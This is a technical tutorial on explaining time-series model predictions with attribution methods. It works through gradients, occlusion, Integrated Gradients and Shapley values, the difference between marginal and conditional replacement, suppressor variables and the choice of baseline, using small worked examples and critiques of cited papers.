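# Explaining time-series models: temporal attribution methods and their evaluation

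## What it means to explain a time-series model's prediction

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure through a night in intensive care, the vibration of a pump, or the daily sales of a shop. A time-series model uses these measurements to produce a diagnosis, an alarm or a forecast. Many of these models are neural networks, and people can't tell why a network produced a particular output by reading its parameters. Attribution methods offer a partial explanation. Given a trained model and one input, they assign each measurement a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers developed most of these methods for images and text and later applied them to time series.

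### The input table and the three kinds of output

The input is a table $X$ with $T$ time steps and $D$ variables. Each cell $x_{t,d}$ holds the value of variable $d$ at time $t$, so an hour of minute-by-minute readings from three pump sensors makes 60 × 3 = 180 cells. The model is a function $f$ that turns the table into a number. Often it produces several numbers, such as one probability per class, and the analyst has to choose which one to explain. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) explains the probability of the class that the model ranks highest, and defines an attribution as a second $T \times D$ table of scores. The scores may be signed, with positive scores for readings that raised the output and negative scores for readings that lowered it, or unsigned, showing only the size of the effect. Jang and colleagues observe that most recent methods built for time series are unsigned,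 although users typically want to find the readings that push towards the prediction.

The simplest output is one label for a whole window. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), the first large benchmark of attribution on time series, studies this case, in which the label comes after the last time step and any step may contribute to it. Asking why the model chose a class can mean asking why that class's score is high or why it is higher than another's. For example, part of a heart recording may raise the scores for an arrhythmia and another diagnosis equally. That part helps explain why the arrhythmia's score is high, but not why the model chose the arrhythmia over the other diagnosis.

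Other models update their output at every time step. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, explain models that estimate $p(y_t \mid X_{0:t})$, the probability of an outcome given everything measured up to time $t$. A doctor may want to know why the risk is high now, or why it rose now. A kidney value that has been bad for three days may explain most of the current risk but none of the rise, because the risk is $f(X_{0:t})$ and the rise is $f(X_{0:t}) - f(X_{0:t-1})$. In one of the paper's simulated tests, which isolates timing, the label switches to 1 as soon as a spike appears in one particular variable out of three. A correct explanation identifies that variable at that moment and leaves out the spikes added to the other two.

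A forecasting model returns several numbers at once, one for each horizon, the distance ahead that the forecast reaches. Explaining the forecast means finding which lag, or distance back in the input, drives the forecast for each horizon. In a model of electricity demand, the last reading may matter most for the next hour's forecast, while yesterday's reading at the same time of day may matter most for tomorrow's. One set of scores for the whole forecast would blend the two. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, therefore arrange the attributions in a matrix of lags against horizons, and criticise existing methods for lacking explanations specific to a horizon. With $T$ input time steps, $D$ variables and $H$ horizons, a full explanation has $T \times D \times H$ numbers.

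An analyst has to settle on one of these questions before choosing a method. Attribution libraries make it tempting to choose the method first, because they produce a heat map for almost any model in a few lines of code, whatever the user wanted to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the general methods, explains that the question a heat map answers depends on choices inside each method, such as what it means for an input to be absent and which alternative input serves as the point of comparison. The survey also warns against reading the scores causally. An attribution describes the model's output, and it supports conclusions about what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed the blood pressure only under assumptions that users rarely state.

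### Four general tools

Let $i = 1, \dots, n$ index the cells, with $n = T \times D$. Let $x'$ be a table of the values that replace readings when a method "removes" them. Zero is a common choice, and a later section compares the alternatives.

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one cell:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a reading changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every cell. It can miss an input's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though the output would fall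 to 0 if $x$ were 0. The same problem arises when an alarm score has already reached its maximum.

Occlusion replaces a cell and records the change in output:

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, only one extra run per cell. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the result depends strongly on how many inputs the user removes together. In their image example, the attribution map focused on the main subject only when the covering patches were large.

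Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to repair the gradient's failure on flat stretches, starts from the table of replacement values and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the cell has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

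The scores of all cells add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the cells in the set $S$ keep their values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

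where $N$ is the set of all cells. The formula looks worse than the idea. Start with every cell removed, restore the cells one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives; the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. These scores too add up to the gap between the actual output and the output with everything removed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other way of splitting an output into a sum of credits has three properties together: the credits sum to the output, an absent input gets none, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same. The proof takes $v$ as given, however, and so leaves open how to remove a cell.

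Attribution methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The tables in the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues have 50 time steps and 50 variables, or 2,500 cells. For one such table, the gradient takes a single backward pass, occlusion takes about 2,500 runs of the model, and an exact Shapley value computed directly from the formula takes $2^{2500}$ evaluations of $v$, which is infeasible. Practical methods therefore mostly approximate the value, though some exploit the structure of one kind of model. Sarpong and Commey note that the TreeSHAP algorithm, for example, computes exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees in a manageable time.

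### A forecaster with two readings

A small model shows what the four formulas compute. It receives an earlier and a later reading and forecasts that the next value will equal the later one, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the forecast is 1. The replacement value is 0.

The gradient is 0 for the earlier reading, $x_1$, and 1 for the latest, $x_2$, because the output rises one for one with $x_2$ and does not depend on $x_1$. Occlusion also gives 0 and 1, because setting the earlier reading to 0 leaves the forecast at 1, while setting the latest to 0 lowers it to 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies each reading's distance from the baseline by the average slope, which gives 2 × 0 = 0 for the earlier reading and 1 × 1 = 1 for the latest. The Shapley value averages each reading's effect over the two orders in which the readings can be restored. In both orders, restoring the earlier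 reading changes nothing and restoring the latest adds 1, so the averages are 0 and 1.

All four therefore give $(0, 1)$, but the gradient's 1 is a slope, while the other three are amounts of output. Had the latest reading been 5, the gradient would still be 1 and the others would be 5. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and illustrate the difference with a linear model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The second investment has a much larger slope, but for someone who has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100.

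Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value coincide here because the forecaster is linear. Ancona and colleagues show that occluding a reading with zero gives an attribution equal to the reading times the forecaster's average slope as that reading alone moves from zero to its actual value. When the slope is the same everywhere, the path a method takes from $x'$ to $x$ doesn't affect the result. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a case where the path matters, the lower of two readings, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input $(1, 3)$. They compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value; the gradient and occlusion attributions follow from the formulas above.

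| Tool | Latest reading, input (2, 1) | Lower of two readings, input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

All the methods in the right-hand column work as intended. The gradient and Integrated Gradients pick out the reading that currently sets the output. Occlusion gives each reading a score equal to the whole output, because losing either one would remove all of it, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. The Shapley value splits the credit because neither reading produces any output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were defending their own method, concede that preferring one of the last two results is "somewhat subjective".

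Such disagreement is normal in the field. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods define absence in the same way and use the same point of comparison. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the format itself is flawed, because giving each cell one score loses the dependencies between readings that make up a temporal model's actual reasoning. The example of the lower reading gives this objection some support, since two separate scores cannot show that two readings matter only in combination. Still, a table of scores can answer narrower questions, such as which sensor's failure would cancel an alarm,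 and nearly all the available evidence concerns such tables.

### Describing the model and finding the signal

Users expect an attribution to meet two standards, which they often conflate. Faithfulness is agreement with what the model computes, so the output should depend on the readings that the explanation scores highly. Localisation means that high scores fall where the informative pattern lies in the data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, phrase these standards as two checks. The first is whether the prediction degrades when someone removes the high-scored readings, and the second is whether the high scores overlap with the place where the experimenter put the distinguishing pattern.

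A faithful explanation can fail the localisation check. Suppose that a pump fault raises one sensor's reading during minutes 21 to 25 of every faulty hour, and that healthy hours show no such rise. A classifier that tests only whether minute 23 exceeds a threshold will label every hour correctly. The faithful explanation attributes the prediction entirely to minute 23, so it finds one of the five informative cells. An explanation that marked all five would get a perfect localisation score but misdescribe the classifier, because overwriting the other four readings doesn't change the output. A script that highlights unusually high readings without running the classifier would score just as well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, that a localisation score depends on the input and its label, while the true explanation depends on the input and the model.

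Trained networks may rely on only a few of the steps that distinguish two classes. Baer and colleagues generated series of 150 steps in which the classes differed only in how long the signal stayed at a raised level, 30 steps or 60. Two neural networks classified every test series correctly, but for the class with the longer raised stretch, Integrated Gradients ranked the raised steps slightly worse than a random ordering would, with both networks. The researchers think this is probably because attribution methods concentrate on the points where the level changes, and they note that a model may legitimately rely on such sparse markers. This remains a conjecture, because scores based on removing readings were also low on these data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the attributions are poor or accurately reflect a network that uses few steps. Across the eight datasets in the study,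 scores for locating the known class difference correlated weakly with scores based on removing readings (rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.291 within each class), so one is a poor guide to the other.

Localisation can stand in for faithfulness only when the planted signal alone separates the classes and the model is accurate. Baer (2026) gives this condition in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating artificial test series, because such a model probably uses the signal. Even then, it may not use all of it, as the pump classifier shows. The inference fails if the generating process accidentally leaves another difference between the classes, such as in the signal's overall statistics, that the network can learn as a shortcut. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises the same objection to any ground truth taken from data, and prefers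 to take it from a model simple enough that its weights can be read directly. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) criticises both ideal ground-truth explanations and removal checks, and proposes a measure that relies on neither.

Which standard matters depends on who is using the explanation. An engineer who suspects that a classifier has learned the wrong thing needs a faithful explanation, and an attribution map that highlights the fault when the model ignores it would mislead them. A technician deciding which part of the pump to open needs to find the fault, so a faithful explanation helps only as far as the model relies on signs of that fault.

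### Why heat maps of sensor data are hard to judge by eye

Judging an attribution map by how it looks is unsafe, even for photographs. People often do this, and the explanation seems right to them if the bright area of the map covers the dog in the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that when a map looks odd, inspection cannot show whether the attribution method failed or correctly exposed a model that relies on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the same difficulty as their reason for designing a method from stated principles instead of empirical tests.

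Ismail and colleagues note that people cannot check a saliency map of a multivariate time series by eye, as they can when a map is laid over an image or highlights words in a sentence. Few people can tell by looking which twenty minutes of a vibration trace should matter. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a paper on applying visual interpretation methods to time series, adds that the judgement of domain experts is expensive for studies that rely on it.

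The layout of the picture also misleads. Both axes of an image are spatial, and shuffling either the rows or the columns destroys the content. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) points out that in a time series only changes to the temporal order matter in this way. The order of the sensors is arbitrary, so a pump's temperature sensor can be listed above or below its pressure sensor. A compact bright patch that spans several sensors may therefore result from the order in which they are listed, and the same scores in another order would look like scattered specks.

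Some errors make a heat map look more convincing. In the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, many methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps, whether or not it carried any signal. The resulting heat map shows a clean band at the correct moment. A viewer who knows when the fault occurred would probably accept the map, but it would not show which sensor the model had used.

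## How dependence between readings misleads an explanation

For the small forecaster in the previous section, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all gave the latest reading the whole credit. They agreed partly because a removed reading was always replaced with zero, whatever the other reading was. In a real series, nearby readings are often related. A patient's heart rate at 10:05, for example, is usually close to the rate at 10:04. Statisticians call this dependence on earlier readings of the same variable autocorrelation. Because of it, much of the 10:05 reading can still be estimated from the 10:04 reading after the later one is removed, and an explanation method has to either count that information or ignore it.

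### One forecast, two divisions of the credit

We keep the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ and the window $(2, 1)$. Suppose the readings average zero and each is on average half the previous one, so $X_2 = 0.5\,X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero. We remove a reading by averaging the model's output over values the reading might have had. Marginal replacement draws those values without regard to the readings that are kept, while conditional replacement draws only values that are plausible given the kept readings. The average forecast is then as follows.

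| Readings kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier only | 0 | 1 |
| Latest only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one entry. When only the earlier reading, 2, remains, marginal replacement fills the latest cell with values that average 0. Conditional replacement fills it with values that average half of 2, so the forecast is already 1. The Shapley value of the earlier reading averages its effect when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

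$$\phi_1^{\text{marginal}} = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0, \qquad \phi_1^{\text{conditional}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac12$$

For the latest reading, the same sum gives 1 with marginal replacement and ½ with conditional replacement. The attributions are therefore $(0, 1)$ and $(½, ½)$, so conditional replacement gives half the credit to a reading that the model never uses. Under conditional replacement, the latest reading's share shrinks as the window grows. If the window holds ten readings that halve at every step from 512 down to 1, any one of them is enough to predict the last value of 1. The forecast is then 1 for every set that keeps at least one reading, so each reading gets a tenth of the credit.

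The earlier reading's ½ is mediated influence, which reaches the forecast only through what the reading implies about the latest one. Direct influence is the change in output when only that reading's cell in the table changes. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) splits every step of the Shapley calculation into these two parts and shows that marginal values can contain only the direct part. For a model $\beta x_2$ with $E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1$, it derives a conditional value of $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ for the unused reading, all of it mediated. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, this is the ½ above.

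*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps only the orders of arrival in which a known cause precedes its effects. Here the order of time means that the earlier reading always arrives before the latest, and with conditional replacement the scores become $(1, 0)$. The latest reading scores 0 because it is exactly what the earlier one predicted. Had it been 3, the scores would be $(1, 2)$, where the 2 is its difference from the prediction.

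Whether the earlier reading deserves mediated credit depends on what links the readings. If the load on a pump drives both, setting the earlier one to another value would not change the latest. Conditional values do not account for this and stay at $(½, ½)$. Heskes and colleagues propose causal values, which fill in removed readings according to what an intervention would do. These return to $(0, 1)$.

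A measure of which lags a forecaster relies on can likewise count only each lag's direct effect or include its indirect effects through other lags. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, compute one measure that replaces a single lag with a linear prediction from all the others, and a Shapley measure over all subsets of lags, which also picks up indirect effects. They call the Shapley measure "partial" autorelevance, which is confusing because the classical partial autocorrelation removes the influence of the lags in between. They simulated 1,000 values of a series in which each value depends directly on the values one and three steps back, with coefficients 0.4 and −0.5, but not on the value two steps back. For a fitted linear model, the one-at-a-time measure put the second lag close to zero, while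 the Shapley measure gave small scores to some lags besides the first and third. This is a mild test because the series' autocorrelation at two steps works out at only about −0.04, so the second lag has little indirect influence to pick up.

### Two models that no possible input can separate

Now take away the noise, so that the latest reading is always exactly half the earlier one, and rewrite the forecaster as

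$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1.5\,x_2 - 0.25\,x_1$$

On every possible input, $0.25\,x_1$ equals $0.5\,x_2$, so $g$ equals $x_2$. The original and rewritten forecasters therefore make the same predictions on any test set, but Integrated Gradients gives them different attributions. With a replacement value of 0, its attributions for $g$ are $2 \times (-0.25) = -0.5$ for the earlier reading and $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$ for the latest.

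| Method, input (2, 1) | Original forecaster | Rewritten forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 1.5) |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Shapley, marginal replacement | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Shapley, conditional replacement | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The path that Integrated Gradients takes from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ passes only through possible inputs, because the latest reading is half the earlier one at every point. The problem is in the slopes. The slope for the earlier reading describes how the model's output would change if that reading rose while the latest stayed fixed, which never happens in these data.

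The scores −0.5 and 1.5 are also arbitrary. The model $x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - 0.5\,x_1)$ matches the original forecaster for any $\gamma$, and the rewritten one is the case $\gamma = 0.5$. Its Integrated Gradients scores are $(-\gamma,\ 1 + \gamma)$, so $\gamma = 100$ produces $(-100, 101)$ for a forecast of 1. The training data don't determine $\gamma$, which in a trained network would depend on factors such as the starting weights.

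### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the two positions their usual names. The scores $(-0.5, 1.5)$ are true to the model because the rewritten forecaster contains a term in the earlier reading, and overwriting that reading with 0 raises the forecast from 1 to 1.5. The scores $(½, ½)$ are true to the data because either reading alone is enough to know the forecast. They are the same for both forecasters because the forecasts are the same.

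Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. Their example has two binary inputs that are always equal and a model that returns the first. When both inputs are 1, conditional Shapley values give the ignored input ¼, and marginal values give it 0. They distinguish the property of the object in the world from the number fed into the program. The program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. Setting one input by hand breaks its link to the others, and marginal replacement computes the average output after such an intervention. This matters in practice for sensor data. If a transmission error corrupts the earlier reading, the original forecaster's output is unaffected, but the rewritten one's is wrong. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds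 that marginal values are much simpler to estimate.

The case for conditional replacement starts from the fact that marginal replacement can create unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". No such record appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may mean little. With $\gamma = 100$, the marginal score of the earlier reading comes entirely from model behaviour that no real input has ever triggered.

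Chen and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should decide between marginal and conditional Shapley values, and they ran an experiment for each side. In the first, loan applicants changed the features with the highest Shapley values to their averages, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when marginal values were used to choose the features. I would expect this, because for a linear score the marginal Shapley value of a feature is exactly how much the score falls when the feature is set to its mean, so the test favors marginal values by construction.

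The other experiment used real gene measurements and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse and linear, and such models tend to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because the dropped genes also received credit. This suits a biologist choosing genes for the laboratory but may not suit someone auditing the model. Chen and colleagues note, however, that credit for an excluded feature can help an auditor by revealing that a model reconstructs a sensitive attribute from its correlates.

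### The DAG-faithfulness argument

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, whose complaint about giving each cell one score came up earlier, tries to settle the matter with a formal criterion. It represents a forecaster as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, a diagram of arrows without loops. An arrow runs from a reading to the forecast only if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the other readings are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph it implies has the same conditional independences. The paper reduces this to two conditions:

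- On-manifold evaluation: models that agree on every possible input must receive identical attributions.
- Conditional separation: a reading must score zero whenever the forecast is independent of it given the remaining readings.

Marginal Shapley values violate on-manifold evaluation because they score the original and rewritten forecasters differently. Conditional Shapley values satisfy it but violate conditional separation, because they give ½ to a reading that makes no difference once the latest reading is known. The paper's conclusion that Shapley explanations are not DAG-faithful in general therefore holds.

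Its proof sketch gives a different reason, which fails. The sketch takes the noisy series with the original forecaster and claims that the earlier reading gets a nonzero Shapley value with either kind of replacement, because of autocorrelation. The marginal calculation above gives exactly zero. So does the paper's own experiment, which reports 0.00 on this model for KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation that relies on marginal replacement. (A later section covers the measured scores of all eleven methods.)

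The longer proof in the appendix doesn't fix this. It defines "marginal" influence as the shift in the average forecast when one reading becomes known, $|E[f \mid X_1] - E[f]|$. For the earlier reading in the example, this is 1, which is the value in the conditional column of the first table. The proof then extends the result to any method whose score is at least some positive multiple of this quantity, and lists SHAP among them. But marginal SHAP gives the earlier reading a score of zero, so it doesn't meet that condition.

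Conditional separation also leaves the forecast unexplained in the noise-free case. The earlier reading determines the latest exactly, so the forecast is independent of the latest reading given the earlier one. It is also independent of the earlier reading given the latest. The condition therefore requires a score of zero for both readings, even though the forecast is 1. The paper draws an arrow from the latest reading to the forecast in this case, but its own definition removes that arrow. The arrow returns with even a trace of noise, so the result for closely dependent sensors can depend on a tiny amount of noise.

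The paper recommends a table indexed by source variable, target variable and lag, but one number per reading can meet both conditions. One such score is the average size of the change in output when a reading is replaced with values drawn given all the others. It uses only possible inputs and is zero when the forecast is independent of the reading. However, it also gives zero to readings that duplicate each other.

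### Two copies of one signal

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same bearing always agree, and an alarm takes the higher reading, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Both read 1, and the replacement value is 0. Replacing either reading leaves the alarm at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero, even though replacing both would lower the alarm to 0. Occlusion gives too little credit here, whereas it gave too much in the earlier example that took the lower of two readings, where each reading received the whole output. The Shapley value splits the credit equally in both cases.

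The alarm in this example needs only one copy of the signal, but a model can also use both copies and appear to use neither. If a model averages the two sensors, occlusion with zero gives each an attribution of ½, but conditional replacement gives both zero because the remaining sensor determines the missing value.

Equal shares can also hide that a model relies more on one input than another. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data. Marginal values showed that it relied more on marital status than on the closely related "relationship" field, while conditional values scored the two equally. Someone deciding which field to drop would need to know this.

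Nearby readings in a time series are often near-copies of each other. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, point out that removing a single observation doesn't remove its information, because later observations of the same variable carry much of it. In a slowly changing temperature trace with one reading a minute, deleting any single reading may barely change the model's output. A flat row in the heat map would then suggest that temperature is irrelevant, even if the model depends heavily on it.

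### A sensor that records only hum

While redundancy can hide a useful reading, another kind of dependence can make an explanation highlight a sensor that contains no information about the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a fault signal plus electrical hum, $x_1 = s + h$, and a second records only the hum, $x_2 = h$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. Statisticians call the hum sensor a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in the other sensor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same arrangement with a heartbeat contaminating a brain recording.

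Take a signal of 1 and a hum of 3, so that the readings are $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. With everything averaging zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values all give $(4, -3)$. Conditional replacement doesn't clear the hum sensor. Suppose that signal and hum are independent and normally distributed, and that the hum has three times the signal's standard deviation. The signal then accounts for a tenth of the first sensor's variance, so a reading of 4 implies an expected signal of 0.4. The hum sensor alone implies 0, and both together give 1. The Shapley values are

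$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.4 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.7, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.4) = 0.3$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analyzed a more general version of this problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Most of the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value, gave the suppressor a nonzero score. These scores can be large. In a 2013 example by Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

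Suppressors can also be earlier readings from the same sensor. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus by subtracting activity before the stimulus from activity after it. The classifier gives the earlier readings a large weight, so someone interpreting the weights might conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

The score of −3 for the hum sensor is faithful to the model, but it would send a technician to the wrong part of the pump. If someone unplugs the hum sensor and it reads 0, the output jumps from 1 to 4, and the −3 correctly describes that change. A deletion test (the removal check from the previous section) would therefore support the score. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think such a score makes the method unfit for most of the purposes people have in mind. They want a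 nonzero score to imply a statistical association between the reading and the outcome (the "statistical association property"). They also question whether the model "uses" such a sensor at all, because if the hum itself grows, both sensors rise together and the output doesn't change.

To address this problem in linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 to score each reading by its covariance with the model's output. The hum sensor, a suppressor, then scores zero because hum and signal are independent. But for the forecaster at the start of this section, the same rule gives the earlier reading a nonzero score, because that reading covaries with the forecast even though the model ignores it.

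Scoring readings one at a time also misses those that matter only together. Martin and Haufe (2026) concede this in *cc-Shapley*, using the example of an outcome that is the product of two random binary inputs. (The example works if the inputs are +1 or −1; with 0 and 1, as printed, each input alone carries some information.) Their alternative keeps the Shapley average over sets of readings but treats the other readings as if someone had set them by hand, not observed them. Once someone has set the first sensor's value, the hum carries no information about the fault, and the hum sensor scores zero. The calculation requires a causal diagram showing that both the fault and the hum feed into the first sensor. An engineer who wired the pump may be able to draw one, but the recorded data alone generally do not determine it.

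## Choosing what to put in place of a removed reading

A trained model usually needs a number in every cell, so a method that "removes" a reading has to replace it with another value. Many libraries fill in zero or the variable's training mean by default, so an analyst can make this choice without noticing.

### One reading, three scores

Take again the forecaster that repeats the latest reading, with the window $(2, 1)$ from a series that averages zero and in which each reading is on average half the previous one. Removing the latest reading can give three different scores:

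- Writing in zero lowers the forecast from 1 to 0, so the reading scores +1.
- Carrying the previous value forward writes in 2 and raises the forecast to 2, so the reading scores −1.
- The conditional mean is half of 2, which is 1. The forecast doesn't change, and the reading scores 0.

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The +1 is how much higher the forecast is than it would be with an average reading. The −1 is the effect of the drop from 2 to 1. The 0 means that the reading matched the 1 already implied by the earlier reading. Averaging the three scores would give a meaningless 0 that looks the same as the third score.

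The sign of a score also depends on the substitute. If a model's output rises with a reading, a positive score shows only that the reading is higher than its substitute.

| Replacement rule | Value written for the latest reading | Score | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +1 | The number 0, in whatever units the model receives |
| Training mean | 0 | +1 | An average reading |
| Random draw from the training data | Varies, averaging 0 | +1 on average | The usual range of readings |
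| Draw from the variable's own past | 2 | −1 | Earlier readings in this window |
| Previous value carried forward | 2 | −1 | The reading just before |
| Moving average of the neighbours | 2 | −1 | Nearby readings |
| Sample from a conditional generator | Varies, averaging 1 | 0 on average | What the kept readings imply |

### Zero and the training mean

Replacing a reading with zero or with the mean gives the same scores in this table only because the series averages zero. If we add 37 to every reading, the window becomes a patient's temperature of $(39, 38)$ °C and the mean becomes 37. Using the mean still gives the latest reading a score of +1, but using zero gives +38, because the comparison is now with a body at freezing point. In Fahrenheit, the mean would give +1.8, which is the same difference in other units, while zero would give +100.4. Standardisation subtracts each variable's training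 mean and divides by its standard deviation. This moves the mean to zero, which is the only case where the two rules coincide.

Zero represents a different value when the data are scaled in other ways. If a pipeline scales each window separately, zero stands for that window's average, so a patient who was feverish all night is compared with their own feverish temperature. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) explain a classifier that uses 37 pressure sensors on an airfoil to detect cuts in the beam supporting it. They use a constant zero to represent an airfoil with no aerodynamic load, since its pressure coefficient would be zero. However, their pipeline also standardises each sample. If the zeros are inserted after that step, they stand for the sample's average pressure and no longer represent an unloaded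 airfoil.

The training mean also has a weakness, because it may be a value that never occurs. A valve that is fully open half the time and closed otherwise has an average position of half open, which it never holds. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations used as a simplified model of chaotic weather. In the raw coordinates, zero is a state that the system never visits. After normalisation, zero is the mean state, which may not be realisable either.

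In seasonal data, replacing a July temperature with the annual mean includes the effect of the season in its attribution. Higgs and colleagues suggest using an average for the day of the year, a reference forecast or another member of a forecast ensemble. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which explains changes in business measures, uses the previous period as the natural reference for month-on-month comparisons. When trend or seasonality matters, it averages over many references, which can come from normal time steps or a time-series model.

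### Readings that equal their replacement

If a reading equals its replacement value, Integrated Gradients gives it zero attribution however strongly the model depends on it, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Occlusion also gives zero, because it replaces the reading with the same value. So if the replacement is the training mean, a reading equal to the mean always gets zero attribution. This would hide the reason if a model classified a patient as stable because their blood pressure was normal.

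Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, warn that methods with a built-in zero reference have this problem, because a zero can matter when compared with a different reference. Higgs and colleagues are less concerned and think that a variable near its mean rightly gets little credit, but their own example gives some reason for caution. Near the centre of the butterfly, where $x$ and $y$ are both close to zero, a small change in either can send the forecast onto the other wing. The plain gradient peaks there, but multiplying it by the reading pushes the scores of $x$ and $y$ towards zero. Someone who saw only the multiplied scores would overlook the region where measurement errors do the most damage.

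Replacing a reading with the mean gives a score of zero to any reading that equals the mean, even if it affects the output. Averaging the output over many replacement values avoids this problem. Suppose that the output is $x^2$, the reading is 0, and other readings are +1 or −1 equally often. Their mean is 0, so replacing the reading with the mean changes nothing. A random draw always raises the output to 1, so the reading scores 0 − 1 = −1, which shows that the reading kept the output low. For a linear model, the two methods give the same score.

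### Substitutes from the same series

Carrying the previous value forward assumes that nothing would have changed without the new reading. This suits an analyst who wants to know why an alarm rose at a particular moment. The kidney value from the first section, which had been bad for three days, would score zero. A slow deterioration would score low, because each reading barely differs from the one before.

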